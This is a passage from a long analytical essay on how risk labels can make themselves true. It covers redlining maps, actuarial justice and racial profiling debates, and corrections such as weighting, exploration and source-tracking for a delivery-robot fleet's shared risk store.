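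HOLC had made about 90% of its loans before it began mapping, so its own lending cannot be the explanation. The more likely route was the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured private mortgages and received copies of the maps. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, examined more than 16,000 loans that HOLC made or the FHA insured in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. HOLC had lent widely in areas it later coloured red. The FHA had largely avoided those areas from the start, and this changed little after the maps appeared. In Greensboro, which had about 1,300 Black homeowners, the researchers found one FHA-insured loan to a Black borrower.

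These records are strong evidence that HOLC's maps did not cause the FHA's exclusions in the three cities, but they don't show that the exclusions were harmless. The FHA had its own risk ratings, nearly all of which it later destroyed. In Chicago, where a copy survives, 82% of the population lived in areas that had the same grade on both agencies' maps. Aaronson and colleagues accept that their estimates include the FHA's influence wherever the two maps' boundaries coincide. The gaps may therefore measure the harm done by federal risk labels in general, with HOLC's maps as a rough record of where those labels applied.

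### How far the maps recorded existing conditions

Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *The HOLC Maps*, that the mapmakers may simply have been good observers. Using census records from large northern cities, they found that in 1930, at least five years before the first map, house prices were already 9% lower on the future D side of a boundary than on the future C side. The differences between the two sides also grew during the 1930s. A comparison line drawn on a grid is a fair substitute for a real boundary only if local experts had no further knowledge of how neighbourhoods would change. If they did, the later gaps could reflect accurate forecasts.

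The same researchers estimate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4% to 20% of the concentration of Black households in D areas. Most Black families lived deep inside districts that met the criteria for the lowest grade on economic grounds. *Residential Security Maps and Neighborhood Appraisals* (2005), Hillier's study of Philadelphia, found that racial composition predicted the grades even after accounting for housing characteristics. Both findings can be true, since race could have influenced grades in many places without determining the grade most Black households received.

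Comparing cities around the 40,000 cutoff is the best response to the forecasting objection, because an expert's knowledge of particular streets could not determine which cities HOLC mapped. But the comparison includes only 53 small cities, and another policy with the same cutoff could produce the same result. There is good evidence that refusing credit to whole districts damaged them, but much weaker evidence that HOLC's maps caused the refusals.

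An accurate map could also be part of a feedback loop that began before anyone drew it. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues argue that decades of discrimination in jobs, schools and housing had produced the conditions that the maps recorded, and that those conditions then seemed to justify more discrimination. HOLC cautioned in its reports that good mortgages existed in C and D areas and that lenders should make such loans on different terms, but a reader who saw only the map's colours would have missed this.

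### Warnings that prevent the harm

A prediction can also make itself false, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". If a map keeps tourists out of a street where gunmen shoot at unfamiliar cars, no tourists get shot there and the warning looks exaggerated.

In Jabri's study of PredPol, serious crime fell by nearly a third in the boxes shown to officers. Someone who checked the predictions against only the later crime records would conclude that the software had overestimated the danger. Such effects depend on how offenders respond to extra police attention, a central issue in the debate over actuarial justice.

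Retraining can undo a successful warning. Suppose that B has incidents on 10% of visits when nobody takes precautions, and that each percentage point in the published rate lowers the actual rate by 0.6 points. The company publishes 10% and the actual rate drops to 4%. It then publishes 4%, people take fewer precautions, and the rate rises to 7.6%. The estimates swing by smaller and smaller amounts until they settle at 6.25%. If each published point instead lowers the rate by 1.2 points, with a floor of zero, the estimates never settle. Publishing 10% prevents every incident, so the company publishes 0%, and the following year incidents return to 10%.

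### Why later accuracy cannot show that a label was harmless

Suppose a company labels four districts as having incidents on 5% of visits and later checks the records.

| Rate without the label | Rate with the label | How the label looks on later data | What the label did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Accurate | Nothing |
| 2% | 5% | Accurate | Added three points of danger |
| 2% | 2% | Too high | Nothing |
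| 5% | 2% | Too high | Removed three points of danger |

The second column contains everything the company can observe while the label is in use, so the harmful label in the second row looks the same as the harmless one in the first row. The most useful label, in the fourth row, looks like a mistake. With more visits, the company could measure the second column more precisely, but it would learn nothing about the first column.

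More sophisticated accuracy checks have the same limit. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, so no practical statistical test could tell the two apart. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues compare deployed models only with one another. Defining the effect of deployment also requires knowing what would have happened with no model in use.

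For a label on B, that means comparing similar districts with and without it. Telling a 2% rate from a 5% rate takes about 590 visits in each group, even if every visit is independent. Visits to the same street share its conditions, so the company would also need many districts. The comparison would also have to run for a long time. Along HOLC's boundaries, the gap in the Black share kept widening until about 1970, some 30 years after the maps, so a one-year trial would have missed most of it.

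## The critique of actuarial justice and its critics

Suppose a long comparison shows that the label on district B is accurate and that incidents would occur on 5% of visits with or without it. An honest customer in B could still object to losing deliveries because of what other people did. Lawyers and criminologists have debated this objection for decades because police, judges and parole boards often use actuarial methods, in which they decide how to treat a person from the statistical record of a group the person belongs to.

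### From judging individuals to managing groups

Feeley and Simon (1992), in *New Penology*, argued that during the 1970s and 1980s criminal justice officials came to speak less of guilt or the causes of a person's crimes and more of risk and probability. Their aim increasingly shifted from punishing or reforming individuals to controlling dangerous groups at a reasonable cost. They sorted offenders by risk and supervised the riskiest most closely.

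In a 1994 chapter, Feeley and Simon called this approach actuarial justice, by analogy with insurers, who set a driver's premium from the accident record of similar drivers. The teaching site ReviseSociology gives the example of airport screening in which passengers receive points for traits such as age, gender and ethnicity before they arrive. Slingeneyer (2007), in *The new penology*, treats the idea as a framework for analysing changes in punishment. That is a modest claim, since courts may still judge individuals despite a trend towards managing groups.

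Parole boards had used such methods long before the 1970s. Barnes (2008), in *Against Judgment*, describes early tables that sorted prisoners into types such as "Farm boy", "Ne'er-do-well" and "Mean citizen" and gave each type's chance of reoffending. In the 1970s California adopted a parole instrument that used race as one of four factors.

Barnes was reviewing the best-known attack on these methods, Harcourt's *Against Prediction* (2007). Harcourt disputes the idea that the methods came from a lack of interest in the individual, saying that officials categorized prisoners in order to know each one better. He argues that actuarial methods can increase crime and fill prisons disproportionately with members of the targeted group, and that they distort ideas of just punishment. All three arguments can apply even when the group statistics are accurate.

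### How extra checks on one group can increase crime

The argument about crime has four premises. Police can make only so many checks, so checking one group more means checking others less. People offend less when their risk of arrest is higher. The group with the higher offending rate responds less to extra checks than the other group. Finally, the purpose of the police is to reduce crime, not to catch as many offenders as possible.

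Suppose that 200 people offend at a rate of 10% and 800 people at 5%, which gives 60 offences. The police can make 100 checks and at first spread them evenly. They then move 20 checks from the larger group to the smaller one. The smaller group's offending rate falls to 9%, and the larger group's rises to 6%.

| | Checks | Offences | Offenders caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group, even checks | 20 | 20 | 2 |
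| Larger group, even checks | 80 | 40 | 4 |
| **Total, even checks** | **100** | **60** | **6** |
| Smaller group, after the shift | 40 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Larger group, after the shift | 60 | 48 | 3.6 |
| **Total, after the shift** | **100** | **66** | **7.2** |

The police catch 20% more offenders while crime rises by 10%. A department that judged its work by arrests would think the change had succeeded.

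These figures assume that a check deters four times as many offences in the larger group as in the smaller one, since moving 20 checks prevented two offences in the smaller group and allowed eight more in the larger. If a check had the same effect in both groups, the total would stay at 60. If it deterred four times as many offences in the smaller group, the rates would become 6% and 5.25%, and the total would fall to 54. Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling* suggests that crime rises partly because the majority is so much larger. In this model, size makes no difference, because losing 20 checks changes each person's risk by less in a larger group.

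Shalizi, in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, suggests that a group might respond less to policing because its members have few legal ways to earn a living. Shalizi adds that nobody knows how strongly crime responds to policing in the disputed cases, and Harcourt acknowledges that American data on police searches do not measure this. The sociologist Peter Moskos finds the argument intriguing, but "more as theory than as practice".

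Some evidence suggests that people adapt to security measures. *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (Harcourt, 2006) reports that after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply, but bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking rose by proportionally more. A terrorist group could similarly respond to a profile by recruiting people who do not fit it. However, the detectors did not single out one group of passengers, so their effect shows that attackers can switch methods, but not that profiling increases crime.

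### The economists' reply

Economists have accepted part of this argument. In *Targeting the Majority*, Blumkin and Margalioth (2006) explain that deterrence should focus on people who are about equally likely to offend or obey the law. A group can have a high average offending rate and still contain few such people. In the example above, the police would reduce crime by moving checks to the larger group, even though its members offend less.

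Margalioth (2008), in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, goes further and argues that profiling is always efficient if officials do it properly. On this view, Harcourt's example supports profiling people by how they respond to checks instead of by how often they offend. If a check on the group with more offenders deters at least as much crime as a check on anyone else, the example gives no reason to avoid profiling by offending rate.

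Profiling properly would require figures that the police do not have. Harcourt concludes that without such evidence governments have no good reason to limit anyone's right to equal treatment. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to profile, which seems reasonable because profiling is certain to harm innocent people and its benefit is uncertain. But without that evidence, Harcourt also cannot show that profiling has increased crime in practice.

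### The ratchet

Harcourt's ratchet is a growing gap between a group's share of offenders and its share of the people police catch and punish. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population and offends at twice the rate of everyone else, so it contains a third of all offenders. The police start by making 20% of their checks on this group. In each later round, they set its share of the checks equal to its share of the offenders caught in the previous round.

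| Round | Group's share of checks | Group's share of finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% |

The first round's finds are accurate. The error begins when the police use them to decide where to check next, because the higher offending rate then counts twice. Each round doubles the ratio of finds in the group to finds outside it, although the group's true share of offenders stays at a third. The ratio grows faster than in the urn model, where new records are added to the old ones instead of replacing them.

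Diggit Magazine gives Harcourt's figures for a city of a million people, where 8% of a minority of 200,000 offend, compared with 6% of the majority. If the police search 10,000 people at random, they catch 640 offenders, 25% of whom belong to the minority. If they double searches of the minority from 2,000 to 4,000 and keep the total the same, they catch 680, 47% of whom belong to the minority. To catch 40 more offenders, they search 3,680 innocent members of the minority instead of 1,840.

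Arrests and prison sentences also harm a group's employment, schooling and families. In *Henry Louis Gates, Jr., Racial Profiling, and the Review Committee*, Harcourt (2009) argues that this harm is likely to lead to more crime, which would make the label partly self-fulfilling.

Margalioth questions two assumptions behind the ratchet. The first is that more checks don't deter anyone from offending. If that were true, checks could only catch offenders, and the police would catch the most by concentrating on the group with the higher offending rate. The second is that the police move towards that group gradually. If they knew that each check on the group found twice as many offenders, and they wanted only to catch offenders, they would put every check there from the start, so raising the group's share of checks from 20% to 33% and then 50% is an obvious logical mistake.

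This shows that the ratchet isn't a rational policy, but institutions can still follow it. Software that counts incidents without counting visits makes much the same mistake. The rational alternative would also be worse for the innocent members of the group, who would face all the checks immediately.

Barnes replies more usefully that police could recognise the bias in their data and correct for it. In the example, dividing finds by checks would show in every round that the group offends at twice the rate of others, so the police would estimate its share of offenders at a third each time. The ratchet is therefore a fault in how officials use records, and a department can make predictions without causing it.

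It also stops by itself if people respond enough to the checks. A group's share of finds equals its share of checks only when both groups have the same hit rate, the proportion of checks that find an offence. If the two offending rates meet at 6% when the smaller group receives half of the checks, the shares stop changing. The smaller group then contains only 20% of offenders but still makes up half of those caught.

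Harcourt's 2009 article uses the two arguments for different cases. Crime is likely to rise if the targeted group responds less than others, and the ratchet operates even if that group doesn't respond at all. Neither argument applies where a check deters equally in both groups and the police calculate their finds per check. Any remaining objection to profiling in that case must rest on justice.

### Hit rates as a test of prejudice

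Economists often distinguish bigotry from statistical discrimination, which uses group traits to make policing more efficient. *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 2001) proposed a way to tell them apart. In its model, police who want only to find drugs search whichever group has the higher hit rate, the share of searches that find drugs. Drivers in that group respond by carrying drugs less often, until both groups have the same hit rate. If Black drivers have a lower hit rate than white drivers, the police are searching them so often that they find fewer drugs overall, which suggests prejudice.

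Knowles and colleagues applied the test to Maryland and found that the gap in search rates between Black and white drivers was consistent with police having no racial prejudice. Persico and Todd (2004), in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, reached a similar result for Wichita and extended the model to drivers who can change some of the traits that police look for.

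The test's main weakness is that a hit rate is an average, while prejudice affects the lowest level of suspicion at which an officer will search. Suppose that, among the drivers officers might search, every white driver has a 30% chance of carrying drugs, half of the Black drivers have a 10% chance, and the other half have a 50% chance. If officers search anyone with at least a 30% chance, their hit rates will be 30% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers, and the test will wrongly suggest prejudice against white drivers. If they also search the Black drivers with a 10% chance, both hit rates will be 30%, and the test will not detect that officers are using a lower threshold for Black drivers.

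Anwar and Fang, in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, call this the infra-marginality problem. Knowles and colleagues avoid it by assuming that drivers respond to the risk of being searched. Under that assumption, police would keep searching drivers with a 50% chance of carrying drugs until those drivers carried them less often, so such differences could not last. The test is therefore reliable only if drivers know how likely a search is and change their behaviour accordingly. Anwar and Fang instead compared troopers of different races. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *Testing for Racial Discrimination in Police Searches of Motor Vehicles*, used differences between places to estimate the standard of evidence that officers apply to each race.

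More recent evidence casts doubt on the efficiency of unequal searches. *Racial Profiling Without Efficiency Gains* (Feigenberg and Miller, 2020) notes that police search Black and Hispanic drivers more often than white drivers, but these searches are no more likely to find contraband. It found that Texas highway troopers could find more contraband with the same number of searches if they searched all groups at the same rate. The troopers seemed to have little ability to tell who was carrying contraband.

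Even a perfect test of prejudice wouldn't show that a policy reduces crime. Barnes points out that the police in this model want to maximise successful searches. In the example of 200 and 800 people, they would keep moving checks to the smaller group even after total crime had risen to 66 offences, because its hit rate would still be 9%, compared with 6% for the larger group.

### What prediction does to punishment

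Harcourt's argument about justice starts from the fact that officials can count previous convictions and calculate how often people with similar records reoffend, but have no comparable measure of what someone deserves. He argues that sentences have therefore come to depend mainly on criminal history as a proxy for future offending. Two people who commit the same burglary may then receive different sentences because one is judged more likely to reoffend.

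Barnes thinks this is the most powerful of Harcourt's criticisms but does not accept that it is inevitable, because officials can decide what matters before they build a model and remember that the model leaves things out. Harcourt would have the police choose at random whom to check and would remove predictions of danger from decisions after conviction. Barnes objects that someone must still decide which roads to patrol and which crimes matter most, so randomness cannot completely replace human judgement.

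Collins (2018), in *Punishing Risk*, describes how predictions already used in policing, bail and prison management spread to sentencing. Supporters promised better sentencing decisions, more rehabilitation and less imprisonment. Starr (2013), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, objects to tools that include demographic and socioeconomic facts, such as a person's sex or employment, and argues that they violate the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution.

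American courts had already rejected some accurate generalisations about groups. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state's figures showed drunk-driving arrests for 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women. The difference was large, but the law still restricted all young men because of a small minority.

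Starr also argues that these tools predict the wrong thing. A judge who lengthens a sentence to prevent crime needs to know how much the extra time would reduce a person's chance of reoffending, and a high risk does not imply a large reduction. Harcourt's example of police checks depends on the same distinction between how often people offend and how much their offending changes in response.

One reply to Starr is that leaving out a group trait can also be unfair. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores sex will tend to overstate women's risk, and some women might stay in prison longer as a result. Starr's constitutional objection would still apply, but respecting it disadvantages low-risk people.

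### Tools compared with unaided judgement

Courts would still make predictions if they stopped using risk tools. Moore, in *Purblind Justice*, observes that predictions are commonplace in criminal justice, for example when a judge setting bail considers whether a defendant will flee. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin defends structured risk tools on this basis in *Just Algorithms* (2021). A judge's intuition may rest on race, appearance or a recent bad experience without anyone knowing. Outsiders can examine a published tool's factors, measure its errors and compare its results for different groups. Slobogin also hopes the tools will reduce imprisonment by identifying people courts can safely release.

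Slobogin defends a tool only if it addresses the legally relevant question, predicts accurately for the population on which officials use it, and meets fairness standards. A secret tool, or one that nobody has tested locally, loses much of its advantage over a judge.

Harcourt partly agrees. According to Shalizi's review, he does not want to return to the intuition of police officers and jailers, whose predictions the public cannot examine. He and Slobogin disagree about what the alternative to a tool is. On a highway, officers can check drivers at random, so a profile has to do better than random checks. In a bail hearing, the law requires the judge to consider whether the defendant will flee, so the realistic alternative is often the judge's own guess, and Slobogin's case is stronger.

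Sandra Mayson, also a legal scholar, argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that changing the method of prediction cannot solve the deeper problem, because all prediction uses the past as a guide to the future. If past inequality has made arrests or crimes more common in one racial group, a prediction based on that past, whether made by a judge or a program, will carry the difference forward.

Mayson argues that the right response depends on where the difference between groups comes from. If police arrest Black people more often for behaviour that is equally common among white people, as with drug use in Oakland, arrests are a distorted measure of that behaviour and prediction tools should not use them. If the crime itself is more common in one group, better data will not remove the difference.

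The following example shows why. A tool labels people as high or low risk, and the labels mean the same thing for everyone: 50% of people labelled high risk reoffend, and 10% of people labelled low risk do.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 200 |
| Labelled high risk | 100 | 50 |
| People who reoffend | 60 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 140 | 160 |
| Labelled high risk but do not reoffend | 50 | 25 |
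| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 36% | 16% |

The tool is equally well calibrated for both groups, but someone in group 1 who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the high-risk label as someone in the other group who will not reoffend. Changing the threshold for one group could equalise these error rates, but the same label would then mean different things for the two groups.

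Mayson suggests changing what officials do about risk rather than having courts return to intuition, since a judge predicts from the same unequal past. If a high-risk label led to help with housing or treatment, the people in group 1 would receive more help instead of more time in custody.

### Objections to accurate labels

The simplest objection to an accurate label is that it treats people according to what others did. Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), replies that all decisions rely on generalisations. Even a customer's own record predicts the next delivery only because people with such records tend to behave in similar ways. This is true, but a customer can avoid a bad personal record by treating robots well, and cannot change a whole district's record that way.

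In *Racial Profiling*, Risse and Zeckhauser argue that, under certain conditions, profiling need not be unfair or violate anyone's rights. They assume, among other things, that membership of certain racial groups correlates with certain crimes, and that extra checks on these groups prevent more crime than other measures with the same cost and disruption. They treat police abuse and the disproportionate use of race as separate problems. They also say profiling becomes more controversial as the threat becomes less immediate, the check less expected and the burden heavier.

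In *What's Wrong with Racial Profiling?*, Lever replies that profiling cannot be a normal part of policing in a society still struggling with racism, though it might be justified as an extraordinary measure, with special regulation and compensation. Both sides attach conditions to profiling. Lever counts existing racism as a reason against routine profiling even if the statistics are sound, whereas Risse and Zeckhauser believe that supporting profiling is compatible with strong measures against racial inequality.

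Compensation matters because innocent people bear most of the burden. In Harcourt's imaginary city, 92% of the minority members police search have done nothing wrong. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* (2023) describes profiling as collective punishment and argues that burdening innocent people is a choice, although in law punishing them is usually called an error. Taxpayers could share the burden by paying people for searches that find nothing. Otherwise, the public benefits from any extra security while a small group bears most of the burden.

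An accurate group label also gives a person no accusation to rebut. Someone accused of kicking a robot can show that she was elsewhere. But if the company says only that incidents occur on 5% of visits to her district, she may agree with the figure and still have no way to show that it should not count against her. An appeal could have corrected a false entry on Chicago's gang list, but an appeal against an accurate district label would have to let a customer's own history outweigh the district's.

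### Agents that withhold service

Security robots and fraud-detection agents check people, so Harcourt's arguments about crime and the ratchet effect can apply to them almost unchanged. An agent that examines more payments from one group will find more fraud there, and people outside the group may notice that they face fewer checks.

The arguments apply differently to delivery robots that avoid a district. Their visits do little to deter thieves, so a fleet that leaves B removes little protection. However, thieves may follow the robots to A, much as the hijackers changed their methods. The ratchet also works differently, because it depends on extra attention producing extra finds, and the fleet avoids B.

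Hit-rate tests are harder to use when agents refuse service. A search shows whether the driver had drugs, but a refused order has no outcome, so the company can compare only the orders it accepted. If customers in B have to meet a stricter standard, their accepted orders may have fewer incidents than those from A. This comparison uses averages, so it has the same weakness as the test on police searches.

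Harcourt's objection about punishment also needs changing, because a refused meal is much less serious than a prison sentence and a company has no duty to decide what its customers deserve. Starr's constitutional argument does not apply directly to private firms, because the Equal Protection Clause restricts governments, but anti-discrimination laws may restrict firms. Mayson's argument does apply, since any forecast based on old incidents will carry past differences between districts into future service.

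Risse and Zeckhauser's defence gives less support to a delivery company than to the police. They stress that security is a public good and that profiling involves quick decisions or large numbers of people. In most other areas, they see a strong case for using more information about individuals. A delivery company often has that information, including a customer's previous orders. It is also protecting its own property, unless the courier is a person who might be hurt. The company then has a much stronger reason for caution.

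Suppose the company moves 1,000 visits from B, where 5% end in an incident, to A, where 2% do. It can expect 30 fewer incidents, but 950 of the visits it gives up in B would have passed without one. If the usual loss is a stolen dinner, the company could instead charge everyone slightly more or ask customers to meet the delivery at the door. If it refuses the orders, customers in B may not know there was a decision to contest. They also cannot avoid the label by ordering from a competitor if every delivery company reads the same shared store.

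## Ways to correct shared labels

To help the honest customer in district B, the delivery companies must either correct their shared label or act on it differently. Which change would help depends on what is wrong with the label.

| Problem with the label | What can help | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Incident counts rise with the number of visits | Weighting incidents by the chance of a visit | More counts collected the same way |
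| Nobody visits the place any more | Deliberate exploration | Weighting |
| Several entries repeat one observation | A record of each entry's source | A rule that requires more entries |
| The danger has passed | Expiry dates and fresh checks | Fuller records of the past |
| The label made itself true | Withdrawing it in some places and comparing | A more precise measure of the current rate |
| The label is accurate but unjust to act on | Limits on what the company may do with it | Better data |

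### Dropping incidents from heavily visited areas

In the urn model, the officer adds a ball for every discovered incident, so an area visited nine times as often gains nine times as many balls even if both areas are equally dangerous. Ensign and colleagues proposed correcting this by having the officer draw a second ball after each discovery and record the incident only if the two balls differ in colour. If A holds 90% of the balls, the officer discards 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B.

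Suppose A's share of the balls is *x*. On any day, the chance that A gains a ball is the chance of visiting A, times the chance of discovering an incident there, times the chance that the second ball is B's, or *x*λ_A(1 − *x*). For B, it is (1 − *x*)λ_B*x*. Both contain *x*(1 − *x*), so new balls go to A and B in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, whatever the urn already holds. With rates of 10% for A and 11% for B, B ends with 52.4% of the visits instead of all of them.

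In simulations with the Oakland figures, the corrected urns appeared to settle at the true shares. The correction also worked on PredPol without changes to the software, because it filters only the data the software receives. Each simulated day, PredPol trained on the previous 180 days of records. With the correction, its predictions remained noisy but fluctuated around the correct split. When the data included residents' reports, Ensign and colleagues filtered only the discovered incidents, because patrols do not affect what residents report in their model. They expect the method to extend to more than two areas but warn that very small visit probabilities could cause difficulties.

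Vedege (2025), in *Feedback loops and bias in machine learning algorithms for predictive policing*, added a similar filter and a penalty for giving demographic groups unequal attention to a copy of PredPol. The changes reduced feedback and increased fairness but also reduced predictive accuracy somewhat. This loss is hard to interpret if accuracy is measured against recorded crime, because a correction that moves predictions away from skewed records will lower the score even when it brings them closer to the truth.

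The filter corrects new records but not old ones. Suppose two equally dangerous areas, A and B, start with 600 and 200 records. New records then split evenly, but after 800 of them A still has 62.5% of the total. A department that never logged its past visits cannot correct the old records directly, so it may do better to discard them.

### Weighting incidents instead of dropping them

Dropping incidents wastes data. Suppose A and B both have incidents on 10% of visits, and a fleet makes 900 visits to A and 100 to B. The fleet can expect to find 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The filter keeps about nine from each, which is the right ratio, but discards about 82 of the 100 incidents.

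Inverse-probability weighting keeps every observation but gives more weight to those the fleet was less likely to make. In this example, each of the 1,000 visits had a 90% chance of going to A and a 10% chance of going to B, so an incident in A counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and an incident in B counts as 1/0.1, or 10.

| Area | Visits | Incidents | Weight of each | Weighted count | Typical sampling error |
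|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 1.11 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 30 |

The weighted count estimates how many incidents the fleet would have found if it had made all 1,000 visits in that area. Horvitz and Thompson described the method in 1952 for surveys that sample some people more often than others, and Ensign and colleagues present their filter as a variant of it.

Weighting makes the estimate for B right on average, but the estimate is still imprecise because B gets too few visits. B's weighted count could easily fall anywhere between 40 and 160, and cutting its typical error to 10 would take 900 visits. If only one visit in 1,000 went to B, the weighted count would be zero nine times in ten and 1,000 the rest of the time.

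In this example, dividing incidents by visits gives the same answer as weighting. Weighting is more accurate when the chance of a visit varies with the danger. Suppose a visit to B has a 20% chance of an incident on Saturdays and a 5% chance on other nights, and the fleet goes there on 80% of Saturdays but only 10% of other nights. Its incidents per visit come to 13.6%, nearly double the true nightly average of 7.1%. If a Saturday incident counts as 1.25 and any other as 10, the weighted incidents per night come to 7.1%.

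To do this, the routing software has to log the probability with which it chose each visit. Software that always takes the best-looking route has no useful probabilities to log, because its probability of going to B is always either zero or one.

### What weighting cannot correct

If the chance of a visit to B is zero, there are no incidents to weight. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where "label" means an observed outcome, not a risk label. Suppose a company accepts 900 orders, has incidents on 18 of them and refuses another 100. Based on the company's records, the incident rate for all 1,000 orders could be anywhere from 1.8%, if none of the refused orders would have led to an incident, to 11.8%, if all of them would have. For a district where the company refuses every order, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

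An auditor can still learn something from such records without seeing the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) tests whether any possible values of those outcomes would make the current algorithm's trade-off between accuracy and fairness the best available. If none would, a better algorithm must exist.

Another approach is to predict the unseen outcomes. The method in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) estimates them with a model and allows for error in the estimates when making decisions. In three partly simulated settings, it improved fairness more than the methods it was compared with and came close to a program that could see every outcome. However, it learns by making real decisions about people, which the paper acknowledges may not be feasible when the stakes are high. Using orders in district A to predict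 outcomes in district B also assumes that the districts are alike in everything the company hasn't recorded.

Weighting also doesn't correct for differences in detection and reporting. If residents of B report crimes half as often as residents of A, adjusting for visits won't reveal the difference. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution might not work when reports and discoveries no longer reflect true crime rates. The missing information has to come from outside the records, for example from a survey of victims. Even then, the Bogotá simulation showed that using the right reporting rate for a whole district can still put hotspots on the wrong streets.

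If the label itself has raised B's incident rate, weighting will accurately estimate the raised rate but won't show that the label caused the increase. To measure this harm, the company would have to withdraw the label in some randomly chosen districts. It could also reduce the harm by responding less drastically to the label, for example by keeping enough robots in B after dark for the restaurants to stay open.

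### Deliberate exploration

A fleet that avoids a district can learn about it only by sending someone there or getting evidence from people who go there anyway. One simple policy is to reserve a minimum share of trips for the district. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 trips a week and reserves 2% of them for B. After five weeks it has 100 visits, enough to apply the earlier rule based on full counts. If B is ordinary, the test causes no extra incidents. If B is dangerous, the fleet can expect ten incidents instead of two, and keeping the 2% share after that would add about 1.6 incidents a week.

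The share can also shrink as evidence accumulates. *Signed Exposure* (2026) concerns systems that direct attention to people it may harm. In round *t*, its program reserves a fraction 1/√*t* of each group's places for random choice, which is 10% in round 100, 1% in round 10,000, and about 2% of all places over the first 10,000 rounds. A shrinking share works well if the rates stay the same. But by the time the police arrest the gang in B, the share might be too small for the fleet to notice the change, so a fixed minimum is safer where conditions change.

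Fraud investigators can explore by sometimes choosing cases that their model ranks as less suspicious. Insurers usually investigate the claims ranked most suspicious, and *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) explains that the model can then learn the wrong signs of fraud. The paper proposes choosing each claim with a probability proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. If three claims had predicted chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, an insurer with time to investigate only one would choose the third claim one time in ten instead of never. In simulations, models trained this way appeared to learn the true pattern, but the paper leaves a proof for later work.

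The officer in the urn model also chose in proportion to past records, and the records still went wrong. The insurer's model has an advantage because it learns from investigated claims that turn out to be honest, while the urn model ignores visits without an incident. Exploration therefore works best when the program also records checks that find nothing. Incentives such as the bonus for variety that evened out language models' hiring also work best with accurate records, because a program learns little from varied choices if it doesn't record the results properly.

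### How much exploration fairness requires

Elzayn and colleagues also asked how a department could learn to meet their standard, which is that offenders in every district have an equal chance of arrest. In their main model, officers identify offenders perfectly but can each make only one arrest. If ten officers in a district make seven arrests, the department knows that the district had seven offenders that day. If they make ten, it knows only that the district had at least ten.

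Without any assumption about how crime varies, the department would need an impractical amount of exploration. Two possible crime patterns for a district could differ only on rare days, when almost half the residents offend under one pattern and all of them do under the other. To tell these apart, the department needs about half as many officers in the district as it has residents, or 5,000 officers for a district of 10,000 people. A method that guarantees a near-perfectly fair result must therefore send that many officers to each district in turn, many times.

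An officer who makes at most one arrest a day can still estimate the average number of offenders if the daily number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent events with a steady average rate. In a busy district, the officer will make an arrest almost every day, so the estimate relies on the rare days without one. If the average is λ offenders a day, the share of days with none is e^(−λ). An officer who finds nobody on 5% of days can infer that λ = ln 20, or about three offenders a day.

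Elzayn and colleagues prove that a simple procedure then works. Each day the department calculates the best fair allocation from its current estimates, sends out officers accordingly and updates the estimates. If the calculation would leave a district with no officers, the department repeats the previous day's allocation instead, because the estimate for that district would otherwise stop changing, possibly at a wrong value. Over time the estimates approach the true averages, and the allocation approaches the best fair one.

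In Philadelphia's crime records for 2006 to 2016, daily counts were close to a Poisson distribution and the procedure converged quickly. The test treated the recorded crimes as the true ones, so it could not detect unequal reporting. The method also depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If a district had no offenders on 5% of days and ten on every other day, the true average would be 9.5, but the department would still infer three because the lone officer's record would be identical.

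For a delivery fleet, the useful part is the exception, because a rule that no district's visits may fall to zero costs little.

### Who bears the cost of exploring

When a delivery robot tests B, the company risks a dinner and a repair, and the residents get their deliveries back. Police testing of a district puts the burden on residents, who face extra stops, and innocent people get little in return. *Signed Exposure* points out that exploration distributes this burden unevenly, because a learning program picks people whose risk estimates are uncertain. A small group may face more checks than a large one merely because the program has fewer records of it.

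The paper concludes that, under its assumptions, learning has very little downside in the long run, and that the more important choice is which kind of equality between groups to aim for. But later accuracy doesn't make up for the burden on the people checked in the early rounds. Choosing at random from the whole population, as Harcourt would have the police do, spreads the checks evenly. It also gives every person a known chance of selection, which weighting requires.

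If a test visit would endanger a courier, the company can learn about the risk from residents, restaurant owners, or the bus drivers and postal workers who travel through B every day. It can also run a safer test, such as sending an empty robot through B at noon, but this shows little about the risk to a full one at nine in the evening.

### Rules for the shared store

A company can also change what its store accepts and how long entries last. The most basic improvement is to store counts and sources with each label. Robot 7's entry could read "District B: 1 theft in 41 visits, source: Robot 7's log" instead of "District B: high theft risk". An entry such as "rerouted, B high risk" would then add no visits or incidents to the count, so entries that only repeat the label could not strengthen it.

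Researchers have tested the two parts separately. Margalit and colleagues tested source tracing, and Simsek simulated the use of counts. The experiments on admission policies showed that a claim with sources can still be false.
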